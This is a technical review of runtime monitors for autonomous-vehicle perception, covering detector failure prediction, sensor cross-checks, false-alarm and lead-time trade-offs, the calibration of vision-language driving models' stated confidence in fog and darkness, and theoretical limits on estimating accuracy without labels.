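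In *TRIM* (October 2026), Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati presented a similar monitor for a lidar detector. It summarises each feature channel with five statistics and processes four frames covering 1.5 seconds. It tries to detect when the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car, which leaves out most misses that don't matter for driving. On nuScenes its AUROC was 0.704, only slightly better than the 0.686 of a single-frame version.

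They also tested the detector's highest confidence score as a warning sign, with low scores indicating trouble. Its AUROC was 0.44, worse than guessing. They attribute this to frames with many objects, which offer more chances for both a miss and a high score. This supports the doubt about rejecting images by their top scores. The method of Oksuz and colleagues may reject a picture of wildlife but still accept a crowded street where the detector has missed a pedestrian.

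#### Predicting recall at every threshold

The monitor in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling* (Becker, Weiss and Hübner, November 2026) gives the most detailed report. It uses one unlabelled image to predict a detector's recall, precision and number of false alarms at every possible threshold. Becker, Weiss and Hübner applied 17 kinds of artificial degradation to everyday photographs and measured how well a small YOLOv10 model detected people in each condition. They then trained the monitor to predict these measures at each threshold from the detector's features.

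The monitor estimates the detector's average performance in the present condition. It could show that the detector now misses about 40% of people, but not whether it has missed someone in the current frame. The predicted precision-recall curve was off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for a guess that ignored the image. Combining 32 images from the same condition reduced the error to 0.044, and adding more barely helped.

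The car could also use the curves to choose a new operating threshold. The best threshold fell from about 0.27 for clean images to about 0.05 for heavily pixelated ones. Using the monitor's prediction to set the threshold gave an average F<sub>1</sub> of 0.660, compared with 0.641 for a fixed threshold chosen on clean images and 0.662 for the best threshold in each condition.

The degradations were artificial and often severe, and the main test used the same kinds as the training, which probably made the task easier. In a further test on combinations of degradations absent from training, predicting the whole curve worked better than recognising the nearest known condition and using its stored curve, especially far from the training conditions. The stored curves were more accurate for degradation strengths between those used in training.

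### Checking one frame against the next

*PerceMon* (Balakrishnan, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2021) expresses facts about how real objects behave as rules that software can check after every frame. For example, a pedestrian does not vanish for a tenth of a second, so if an object has a score above 0.8 and is away from the edges of the image, the previous frame must contain the same object with a score above 0.7. Another rule catches boxes that jump by requiring at least 30% of an object's box to overlap its box in the previous frame. In a simulator, each check took less than a millisecond with ten objects in view.

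These rules need no training, and a broken rule shows which object is affected. However, they raise a false alarm when a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in the middle of the image, and they raise no alarm for a pedestrian the detector never finds.

*Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a method by Ramanagopal and colleagues that uses two cameras with overlapping views. If the detector finds a cyclist in the left image, the software calculates where the cyclist should appear in the right image and reports a possible miss if the detector has no box there. The method also treats a gap in an object's track as a possible miss. Fog affects both cameras in the same way, so the detector can miss the cyclist in both images, and comparing them then won't reveal the error.

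### Checking the camera against other sensors and maps

Lidar and radar work differently from a camera, so they are less likely to fail at the same time as the camera and for the same reason. A disagreement between two sensors about an obstacle shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. In *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022) use a diagnostic graph for both fault detection (establishing that something is wrong) and fault identification (finding what is wrong). The graph records which components produce which outputs and which tests compare those outputs.

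Suppose a car compares the obstacles found by its camera, lidar and radar in pairs:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera and lidar | Disagree |
| Camera and radar | Disagree |
| Lidar and radar | Agree |

One of their algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains all the test results, which here is a single fault in the camera's output. Other versions either use probabilities, to allow for tests that give wrong results, or train a neural network on the graph. The researchers also derived how many simultaneous faults a given set of tests can identify, which depends on the system's redundancy.

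The algorithms were tested on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. In realistic scenarios, the monitor detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, usually with less than five milliseconds of computation. The simulator recreated several known kinds of failure, so the result is weaker evidence that the monitor would detect unknown kinds.

The rule of the smallest explanation can also lead the algorithm to flag the wrong sensor. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the camera and the lidar and only the radar detects the person, the table would show that the radar disagrees with the other two, and the algorithm would flag the radar as faulty. If all three sensors miss the pedestrian, every test passes and the algorithm detects no fault.

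A car can use a map to check its detector on things that don't move. If the map shows a traffic light 60 metres ahead and the detector finds none, either the detector has missed it or the map is out of date. Maps don't show pedestrians, but a car can record how well its detector worked at each place on earlier visits. Rahman, Corke and Dayoub describe work by Gurău and colleagues in which a robot could drive itself only where past visits suggested its pedestrian detector was likely to do well. Such a record is of little use on a new road, or on a familiar road the first time it snows there.

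### Failures caught, false alarms per hour and lead time

AUROC is convenient for comparing monitors, but it doesn't measure how often the alarm would sound. To find that out, a carmaker has to choose an alarm threshold and count the alarms. The results of Yatbaz and colleagues allow a rough calculation. Their test data have two labelled frames per second, or 7,200 per hour, and about 15% contain a miss. An alarm would be false in the other frames, about 6,100 an hour.

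| Failures caught | Share of good frames with an alarm | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24% | 1,460 | 27% |
| 80% | 50% | 3,060 | 22% |
| 90% | 64% | 3,920 | 20% |
| 95% | 76% | 4,630 | 18% |

At the last setting, an alarm provides almost no information because 15% of all frames contain a miss anyway. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as one signal among several, not as a standalone alarm. The actual number of separate warnings would be lower because alarms in neighbouring frames would merge into one.

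A false-alarm rate that seems low can still be too high for warning a driver. A monitor that makes one decision per second with a false-alarm rate of 5% produces up to 180 false alarms per hour. Reducing that to one per hour would require a rate of about 0.03%. The car's own software can tolerate more false alarms than a driver can if its response is mild, such as leaving slightly more distance to the car in front.

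Lead time is the time between the alarm and the moment when the detector's performance becomes unacceptable. At 100 km/h a car travels 28 metres each second, so an alarm that comes one second late can be useless for a nearby obstacle. A sliding window reduces false alarms but shortens the lead time, because at ten frames per second a ten-frame window takes one second to fill with bad frames.

Yatbaz and colleagues also trained versions of their monitor to predict misses in later frames. The AUROC was 0.697 for half a second ahead, 0.687 for 1.5 seconds and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds. As they acknowledge, many misses persist across frames, so these results don't show that the monitor gives 2.5 seconds of warning. If the detector is already missing a parked car and still misses it 2.5 seconds later, the alarm counts as a correct prediction even though the failure began before it. A proper test would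 count only failures that began after the alarm.

Small samples also make monitors harder to evaluate in bad weather. The Foggy Driving dataset has only 101 real images, according to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*. If the detector failed on 20 of them and a monitor caught 18 of those failures, the monitor's true catch rate could plausibly be from 70% to 97%. Single images also can't be used to measure lead time or false alarms per hour, which require continuous recordings of drives into and out of bad weather.

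### Why recognising rain does not predict harm

Imagine 1,000 minutes of driving, 100 of them in rain, and a monitor that recognises rain perfectly.

| Weather | Minutes | Minutes in which the detector works badly | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 100 | 30 | Yes |
| Dry | 900 | 45 | No |

The monitor detects rain with an AUROC of 1, but its AUROC for predicting poor detection is only 0.66. It catches 30 of the 75 minutes in which the detector does badly, and 70 of its 100 alarms are false. Drizzle may hardly affect the detector, while a low sun or a crowded crossing can cause misses on a dry day.

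The same weather also harms some detectors more than others. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*, added simulated fog, rain, snow and darkness to 7,481 KITTI images and tested three detectors on the same scenes. They required an F<sub>1</sub> of at least 0.65 for vehicles. The table includes the strongest darkness combined with half-strength fog, which lets through about 22% of the light from an object 50 metres away.

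| Detector | F<sub>1</sub>, clear | F<sub>1</sub>, fog and darkness | Conditions passed, of 4,201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 0.782 | 0.643 | 3,007 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.734 | 0.663 | 2,266 |
| RT-DETR-L | 0.699 | 0.667 | 489 |

The best detector in clear weather is the only one that fails in this combination. The differences there are small, so the ranking alone is weak evidence. In a stronger test, Li and colleagues used measurements of one detector to predict whether another would pass. The share of wrong predictions rose from 0.95% to 34.5%. After correcting for some detectors' lower overall scores, 12.3% of predictions were still wrong, because the detectors also differed in how strongly they reacted to fog compared with darkness.

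Becker and colleagues similarly found that knowing whether two degradations were of the same family, such as noise or blur, hardly helped to predict whether a single detector would respond to them in the same way (an AUROC of about 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing). A weather label therefore has to be combined with measurements of the particular detector at different levels of fog, rain and darkness.

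For combinations of three kinds of weather, Li and colleagues could make such measurements by choosing about 69 of 729 settings to test and predicting the rest accurately. A car that can estimate the density of the fog could then look up whether its detector still meets the requirement. Whether it does also depends on the scene. For a new view on a route with existing measurements, the method predicted correctly in 78% of weather conditions, and in 82% after four tests on that view. Those tests need labelled vehicles, so a car could not run them while driving.

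## Driving models that state their confidence in words

Some newer driving models accept questions in ordinary language, so a developer can ask for the model's confidence that the road ahead is clear and might get the answer "yes, 90% sure". In most tests so far, the stated confidence has stayed high even when fog or darkness made the answers wrong.

### Three sources of confidence

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and generates text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, and at each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token. Developers of driving systems use these models to describe a scene, explain a manoeuvre or recommend an action. A vision-language-action model also outputs movements. Nvidia's Alpamayo-1.5, for example, predicts a path for the car and can answer questions about the scene.

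Suppose the question is whether a pedestrian is on a crossing. If the model gives the token "no" a probability of 0.85, that is its confidence in the answer. For an answer of *T* tokens, a common choice is the average probability of the generated tokens:

*c* = (1/*T*) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> *p*<sub>*t*</sub>.

A second source is agreement among repeated answers. The developer asks the question ten times, with some randomness in the output or with different wordings, and if eight answers are "no", the confidence in "no" is 0.8. The third source is a figure that the model states when the prompt asks for one. The model generates a figure such as "90%" as tokens, like any other text, so it need not match the first two measures.

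Agreement between a model's answers can mislead because the model can repeat the same mistake. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models on questions about driving in bad weather. The models answered consistently on 79% to 87% of reworded questions, but five of the six got only 37% to 52% of negated questions right, where guessing would give 50%.

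### DriveBench: clean, corrupted and missing images

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) introduced DriveBench, the best-known test of whether a model's answers about driving depend on the image. The test uses 200 scenes from nuScenes and 1,261 questions about what road users are doing, what they will do next and how the car should drive. The researchers tested 12 models on clean images, on images with 15 types of artificial corruption such as fog, snow, darkness and water on the lens, and on black images, which leave only the text of the question.

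For open questions, another language model graded the answers out of 100. GPT-4o scored 75.8 on planning with clean images, 75.4 with corrupted ones and 73.2 with black ones. The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about how a road user is moving, where guessing would give about 33%.

| Model | Clean images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
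| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion parameters | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, 72 billion parameters | 60.0% | 23.5% |

People answered 93% of the questions correctly with clean images. The first three models did about as well without an image as with one, probably because the questions name the camera and the object's position in the picture, which helps a model guess the direction of travel. Stable accuracy under corruption therefore doesn't prove that a model is robust, since the model may have made little use of the image.

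Xie and colleagues found that models explicitly acknowledged a corruption only when the prompt raised it. In one experiment they named the corruption in the question, for example by asking about the important objects "in the snowy day". GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 8 points in snow, 9 in fog and 13 in darkness, and some models began answering that they could not determine an object's movement. In another experiment they asked directly which corruption was present. For weather and lighting, the smaller Qwen2-VL chose correctly 77% of the time, GPT-4o 57%, and DriveLM, a model trained for driving, 21%. One version of LLaVA-1.5 reached 70%, yet LLaVA-1.5 still answered "going ahead" to questions about movement under every corruption.

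The first experiment is weaker evidence of awareness than Xie and colleagues suggest. The question named the corruption in the image, so the extra caution could have come from the word "snowy" alone. Asking about a "snowy day" with a clear image would test whether the word is enough to cause it.

### Changing the evidence and keeping the question

The models in DriveBench date from 2024 or earlier, but studies from 2026 found similar problems. Gangisetty and colleagues added artificial fog, rain and snow to 24 clear street scenes and asked the same yes-or-no questions about each version. On average, the models changed their answers in only 29% of pairs. The ideal figure is below 100%, because some answers, such as whether there is a traffic light, should stay the same. But the models ranged from 13% to 39%, so some responded to the weather much less than others.

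*Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das, 2026) also defines when a model should decline to answer. In its benchmark, DriveAnswer, a model gets each question twice, once with all the images it needs and once with some of them missing. For example, it might see several frames of a car and then only one, which doesn't show whether the car is moving. To pass, the model must answer correctly the first time and decline the second time.

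Gemma-4-12B, the best of five models, answered 67% of questions correctly when it had the evidence, but it both answered correctly with the evidence and declined without it on only 44%. Without the evidence, it still answered 30% of the questions, and the other four models answered 51% to 71%. Training on paired examples, with and without the evidence, reduced these unsupported answers from 30% to 0.4% for Gemma and from 51% to 1.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. A developer can therefore teach a model to decline when a view or an earlier frame is missing. However, the remaining images were clear, so the result doesn't show that the same training would work in fog.

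### The stated figure in fog and darkness

Fauzan and Surya (2026), in *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, measured accuracy and stated confidence as artificial fog thickened. The share of light that reaches the camera directly from an object at distance *z* is

*t* = e<sup>−3.912*z*/*V*</sup>,

where *V* is the visibility. For an object 10 metres away, this share is 53% when the visibility is 62.5 metres and 8% when it is 15.6 metres. The researchers used everyday photographs and asked five small models to identify an object in a red box from four options. They also tried three ways of asking for a confidence figure. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-2B on 300 images.

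| Visibility | Accuracy | "How confident are you?" | "How likely is it that you are correct?" | "Give a low number if the image is too unclear" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog | 99% | 95% | 99% | 98% |
| 62.5 m | 98% | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| 15.6 m | 74% | 93% | 84% | 93% |
| 7.8 m | 36% | 89% | 76% | 92% |
| 1.95 m | 22% | 90% | 73% | 96% |

The column headings paraphrase the prompts. The second wording produced the largest drop in stated confidence, but confidence was still 73% when the model was only guessing. The explicit instruction to give a low number for an unclear image didn't help. Even for a blank grey image, the average stated confidence was 90%.

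The same model could also respond to fog by choosing an answer that expressed uncertainty, but how often it did so depended on the wording and format of the question. With visibility fixed at 7.8 metres, it chose "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide" for 85% of questions when that was an option. When the option was "I don't know" instead, it chose that for 53%. When the question was whether the box contained a particular object, with "yes" and "no" as the other options, it chose the "too unclear" option only 1% of the time.

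Token probabilities did little better in thick fog, averaging 0.81 for this model at 1.95 metres. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) found that they can be more useful than stated confidence in milder conditions. Ferdous degraded 100 photographs of food in six ways, and the average confidence stated by Qwen2-VL-2B always lay between 87% and 90%. Under strong glare, a correct answer had a higher token probability than a wrong one 91% of the time, compared with 69% for stated confidence. (The model made only one error on clean images, so the even larger advantage there means little.) In severe darkness, accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, while the average token probability fell by 6 points and the average stated confidence by 3.

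Post-hoc calibration can't repair a stated confidence that is nearly constant. Ferdous fitted temperature scaling on clean images, but this raised the calibration error in severe darkness from 65% to 76%.

Larger models may do better. With Qwen3-VL-4B, stated confidence fell to 61% in the thickest fog, though accuracy was 31%. *Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026) describes the effect of size on stated confidence as contested. Ferdous also describes a 2025 study by Borszukovszki and colleagues in which GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus remained overconfident on corrupted images. Those models are now old, and results for them and for very small models are a poor guide to the strongest current ones.

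Training can directly target the confidence a model states. *VL-Calibration* (2026) trains a model to state one confidence for what it sees and another for its reasoning. To measure how much an answer depends on the image, the method compares the model's outputs for the original image and an altered one. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tests whether a model's stated confidence depends on the analysis it writes first. In the visual part of the test, varying this analysis barely changed the distribution of confidence scores in about 64% to 73% of cases before calibration training, and in 70% to 79% after it. Better average calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that the stated confidence comes from the written analysis.

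### Confidence in a movement

A vision-language-action model needs a confidence for what it is about to do. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied this with simulated robot arms. In some of their models, each movement consists of seven tokens, for example one for opening or closing the gripper. If *p*<sub>*d*</sub> is the probability of the chosen token for component *d*, the confidence is

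*c* = (1/7) Σ<sub>*d*</sub> *p*<sub>*d*</sub>.

Zollo and Zemel check the calibration of the average confidence against how often the robot arm completes its whole task. An average can hide low confidence in one component, since six probabilities of 0.9 and one of 0.3 average 0.81. They found that some components were overconfident and others underconfident, so they propose applying Platt scaling to each component separately before averaging.

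Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction reduced the calibration error by up to about 40% for one model, OpenVLA. The arm still followed only the original instruction. Calibration generally improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. For example, after an arm had knocked over a bottle, the model could still assign a high probability to its next movement although the task had already failed.

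Applying this to cars is difficult. A robot's trial ends in success or failure, whereas a carmaker would have to define success for a stretch of driving, perhaps as keeping a safe distance from everyone for the next five seconds. The model could also assign a high probability to a movement for the wrong reason. If fog completely hides a pedestrian, for example, the model may assign a high probability to driving straight on.

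Most evidence on driving models concerns their answers to questions. *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Mammen and colleagues, 2026) tested Alpamayo-1.5 and four other models under artificial glare, fog, blur and lens dirt. (Two of the four researchers work at Mercedes-Benz.) On questions about nuScenes scenes, Alpamayo's accuracy fell from 50% on clean images to 47% in fog and 45% in glare, while its calibration error rose only from 19% to 20% and 22%. Even on clean images, its uncertainty hardly separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.52. Glare affected Qwen3.5-9B more, reducing its accuracy from 42% to 30% and raising its calibration error from 50% to 63%. These results don't show whether Alpamayo's confidence in a path is calibrated.

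### General caution or knowledge of its own errors?

A model that becomes more cautious in fog may only be repeating the common knowledge that fog is dangerous. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used real recordings made in fog, rain, sleet and snow, along with some made in normal weather. For some questions, the model had to name a safe action when visibility was poor. For others, it had to judge whether the camera, lidar or radar could observe a particular object fully, partly or not at all.

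GPT-5 chose the right action 92% of the time but judged observability correctly only 44% of the time, where guessing among three levels would give 33%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 99.6% and 12%. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best observability score among the existing models, 54%, but it had also helped refine the labels, which may have favoured it. A model could score well on actions by always choosing the cautious one, without any information about what its sensors had missed.

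Gangisetty and colleagues found that Moondream, the smallest model they tested, answered 80% of questions correctly at night but only 37% on clear days, because it tended to recommend precautions such as headlights whether or not the scene required them.

An experiment could distinguish between three explanations for the confidence figure a model states by independently varying the wording, the weather and the difficulty of the question. The table uses made-up numbers to show what each explanation predicts.

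| Image and question | Actual accuracy | Figure follows the wording | Figure follows visible fog | Figure follows the model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, nearby van | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Clear, nearby van, question mentions fog | 90% | 60% | 90% | 90% |
| Foggy, nearby van | 90% | 90% | 60% | 90% |
| Foggy, distant pedestrian | 50% | 90% | 60% | 50% |
| Clear, half-hidden pedestrian | 50% | 90% | 90% | 50% |

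The third and fifth rows matter most because in them the fog is harmless or the difficulty has another cause. With 400 independent questions per row, an accuracy of 50% would have a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is small enough to tell these predictions apart.

A model could still produce the last column from the general fact that distant or half-hidden people are hard to see. The experiment therefore needs two models that make different errors on the same images. Suppose model A identifies 50% of the distant pedestrians in fog and model B, after extra training on foggy images, identifies 80%. If both output 65% as their confidence, their figures reflect how hard such images are in general. If A outputs about 50% and B about 80%, and neither prompt mentions the extra training, the figures contain information about each model's own error rate. The researchers should also test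 whether A's figures predict A's errors on individual questions better than B's figures do.

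## Whether a system can always know that its performance has dropped

All the monitors described so far overlook some failures. Better training might reduce the number, but a sceptic could argue that no monitor can ever catch them all:

1. A detector's performance is how well its boxes agree with the objects that are really there.
2. While the car is driving, nobody supplies the correct boxes.
3. A monitor therefore has only the system's inputs, such as camera images, and its internal states, such as the detector's features.
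4. Two situations can produce the same inputs and internal states even though the detector works well in one and badly in the other.
5. A monitor gives the same report in both situations, so it is wrong in at least one of them.

A vision system can't always tell that its performance has dropped. Suppose a drop of water on the windscreen covers part of the pavement and smears whatever is behind it beyond recognition. The image can be the same whether or not a pedestrian is standing there, but the detector has missed someone only if a pedestrian is there. This example doesn't show how often such cases occur, and if they are rare, a car's reports of its own performance could still be very useful.

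The first premise is hard to dispute, although tests measure only agreement with human labels, which can be wrong. In two of the false alarms that Keser and Knoll show, the detector had found distant vehicles or a bicycle that the annotators had left out. The other premises are easier to challenge.

### The truth sometimes arrives later

A car can detect some of its earlier misses while driving, after a delay. A pedestrian whom the detector misses at 80 metres may be easy to find at 30, and at 50 km/h the car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds. The software can then work out where the pedestrian was in earlier frames and count the frames in which the detector missed them.

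Monitoring is much easier when the correct answers are available. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks a model's average error in use. It raises an alarm when a cautious lower estimate of this error exceeds the error measured beforehand by more than a set tolerance. The limit on false alarms holds for any kind of distribution shift. However, the method needs each correct answer immediately, and it assumes that observations are independent, which neighbouring video frames are not.

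A car can estimate how many objects it missed at a distance by checking what it detects closer up, but this check omits objects that the detector never finds. Suppose the detector finds 60 of 100 pedestrians at 80 metres, finds another 20 at 30 metres and never finds the rest. The car would calculate its recall at 80 metres as 60/80, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. If thicker fog reduced the detections to 30 at 80 metres and another 5 at 30 metres, the car's estimate would rise to 86% while its true recall fell to 30%.

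### Other sensors and traces in the image

A second sensor can distinguish situations that look the same to the camera. Jobert, Delubac and colleagues (2024), in *Windshield Integration of Thermal and Color Fusion for Automatic Emergency Braking*, tested this with single drops of water that covered a pedestrian in the camera's view. Without a drop, the confidence score was above 95%. With drops wider than about 3 millimetres, it fell below the operating threshold of 80%. The score from a thermal camera behind the same windscreen stayed high whatever the size of the drop. Water bends visible light like an unwanted lens, but it blocks thermal radiation, so a drop only makes the thermal image slightly fainter. (This was a small test, and most of the researchers work for Lynred, which makes thermal sensors.)

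Adding sensors reduces the number of situations that the system can't tell apart, but some remain. Fog, for example, also absorbs some of the radiation that thermal cameras detect. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) reports that separately designed safety channels do not fail independently. Experiments for NASA and the nuclear industry, among others, have replicated this result. If two sensors each miss 5% of pedestrians independently, both miss the same 0.25%. If the second sensor also misses half of the pedestrians that the first one misses, both miss the same 2.5%. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) leaves open whether developers can build channels that are different enough and equally good, and notes that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves.

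Even with one camera, bad weather usually leaves traces in the image. In *Raindrops on Windshield*, Soboleva and Shipitko (2021) collected 8,190 images, 3,390 of them with raindrops, and developed an algorithm that reliably detects drops in video, which they suggest using for a vehicle's self-check. Such a check can show that the camera has no clear view of the part of the pavement behind a drop, though not whether a pedestrian is there. The planning software could then treat the area as if a parked van were hiding it. This requires a report about each region of the image, because a monitor that rates the whole image may rate it as sharp even when a drop obscures one region.

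*How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) lists the sun, oncoming headlights and reflections from snow or ice as common causes of glare. If glare turns part of the image completely white, that part looks the same with or without a vehicle in it. Yet this failure is among the easiest to recognise, because the software only has to look for pixels at maximum brightness. If the vehicle was visible a moment earlier, the tracker may also still list it.

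A system has more difficulty recognising a failure that leaves no trace, such as a missed detection in a sharp, ordinary image. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* that some faults correspond to nothing in the input.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A monitor doesn't have to be right in every conceivable situation to be useful. Suppose a carmaker's test cars record 1,000 images in which a drop covers part of the pavement, and a pedestrian is behind the drop in 10 of them. A monitor that reports a 1% chance of a hidden pedestrian each time is calibrated, even if all the images look alike. This is a good reply to the sceptic's last step, which treats every report as either right or wrong. But the 1% applies only to places like those where the cars recorded the images. Outside a school the share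 might be 10%, and the images might look the same.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, prove a general result about this problem for classifiers. They assume that a developer knows the exact distributions of the old labelled data, *p*<sub>old</sub>(*x*, *y*), and of the new images, *p*<sub>new</sub>(*x*), where *x* is an image and *y* is its correct label. The developer can determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new images if and only if this knowledge, together with any assumptions about the shift, leaves only one possibility for *p*<sub>new</sub>(*y* | *x*), the probability of each label given the image.

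For example, a classifier might label a cropped image "pedestrian" whenever it contains an upright shape. Its developer has 1,000 labelled crops and 1,000 new, unlabelled ones. The table shows two possible sets of correct labels for the new crops.

| | Old crops | New crops, labelling A | New crops, labelling B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crops with an upright shape | 600 | 360 | 360 |
| Pedestrians among them | 450 | 270 | 90 |
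| Crops without an upright shape | 400 | 640 | 640 |
| Pedestrians among them | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 83% | 72% |
| Miss rate | 10% | 23% | 10% |

In labelling A, an upright shape is a pedestrian 75% of the time, as before, and only the mix of images has changed, which is called covariate shift. In labelling B, pedestrians have become rarer but look the same as before, so 90% of them still appear as an upright shape, which is called label shift. The new images are identical under both labellings, so they can't show whether the accuracy is 83% or 72%, or whether the miss rate has more than doubled. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to show that a method that gives the right answer under one kind of shift must give a wrong answer under the other.

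"Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance" (Garg et al., 2022) shows that estimating a classifier's accuracy without labels is, in general, as hard as finding the best possible classifier. For example, two classifiers might differ only in how they label image crops that contain an upright shape, with one calling them pedestrians and the other calling them signposts. The more accurate classifier is the one whose label is correct for more of those crops. A method that could measure any classifier's accuracy without labels would therefore also reveal which label to give them.

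Under a suitable assumption, a classifier's accuracy on new images can be estimated well. Garg and colleagues propose choosing a confidence threshold so that the share of old images above it equals the classifier's accuracy on them. For example, if the classifier is 80% accurate on the old images, 80% of them lie above the threshold, and if only 65% of the new images do, its predicted accuracy on those is 65%. On new versions of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, the best variant was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. When the new images showed subtypes of the classes that were absent from training, the average error was between 7 and 18 points.

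#### Later results

Newer work has made the assumptions more plausible but has not removed them. Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, calculate an upper limit on the error instead of an estimate. They train a second classifier, the critic, to agree with the original on old images and to disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. Apart from an allowance for limited data, the limit is

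error on new images ≤ error on old images + (disagreement on new images − disagreement on old images).

If the original classifier is wrong on 10% of old images, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of old images and 30% of new ones, the error on new images is at most 38%. This limit holds if the classifier's error rate rises by no more than the critic's rate of disagreement, which here rises by 28 percentage points. Rosenfeld and Garg found that this condition held in nearly all their tests, but a car can't check it without labels. The limit also depends on finding the largest possible disagreement, and *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) questions whether the usual ways of training the critic do so.

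*Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) repeats that the new labels cannot be meaningfully predicted without assumptions about the shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied performance estimation under strong assumptions about where the change comes from. Fog may well break these assumptions, because it can change how pedestrians look at the same time as fewer of them are out.

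### Why no guarantee covers every single image

A different limit applies even if conditions stay the same. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, study prediction intervals, such as a range for a pedestrian's distance. An interval has 95% marginal coverage if it contains the true value 95% of the time on average over all inputs. Conditional coverage requires this for each input separately:

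P(*Y* ∈ *C*(*x*) | *X* = *x*) ≥ 0.95 for almost every *x*,

where *Y* is the true value and *C*(*x*) the interval for input *x*. Marginal coverage has the same weakness as an average limit on misses, because good results in clear weather can hide an interval that is always wrong in fog.

Conditional coverage means that prediction intervals contain the true value at the stated rate for each particular input. Barber and colleagues restate earlier researchers' proof that no useful method can guarantee this for every possible distribution of the data. If inputs vary continuously, the intervals would have to be infinitely long on average. The same image almost never occurs twice, so a finite dataset cannot rule out that the present image is an exception.

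They then tried a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the inputs. A simple way to achieve this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall, because even if all the errors fell in a single group with 10% of the inputs, the error rate there would be 0.5% / 10%, or 5%. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better than this approach.

How much this widens the interval depends on how the errors are distributed. If errors in distance follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres, the interval grows from about ±1.0 to ±1.4 metres, which might be acceptable for planning. The theorem doesn't cover missed objects, but the simple solution would be much harder to apply to them. To keep the miss rate at or below 20% in every group that makes up a tenth of the images, a detector would need an average miss rate of 2%. The detector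 that Taylor and colleagues tested at night produced no matching box for at least 11% of objects.

### When the monitor fails together with the detector

Many monitors use the detector's own features, which may lack the information needed to recognise an error. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025), Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The classifier had never needed to distinguish dogs from cats, so the features of the two overlapped. A monitor that measured how unusual the features were detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. In larger tests, even a model trained directly on the features of familiar and unfamiliar images could not clearly separate them on the harder datasets.

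A detector can miss a pedestrian without triggering an alarm. According to *What's in the Black Box?* (2022), most misses occur because the detector classifies an object as background. If the features of a pedestrian in dark clothes resemble those of an empty wall, the detector outputs no box, and a monitor that uses the same features has no basis for raising an alarm.

Choosing the right layer can improve a monitor's results. Yatbaz and colleagues got the best results from early and middle layers of their lidar detector and the worst from the last one they tested, perhaps because later layers discard useful information. But Keser and Knoll's camera monitor relied mostly on deeper layers for the varied images of BDD100K.

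Another solution is to give the monitor a different task. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (2023) describes a monitor that looks for body parts, which found parts of people whom the person detector had missed. The researchers count such a monitor as useful only if the missed people it finds outnumber its false reports of body parts, and some versions clearly passed this test.

Even a separate model is not fully independent. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) found in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* that models' errors tend to coincide, particularly if the models have similar algorithms or training data, or share a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt for many tasks). A carmaker that builds its detector and its monitor from the same foundation model should therefore expect them to fail together sometimes.

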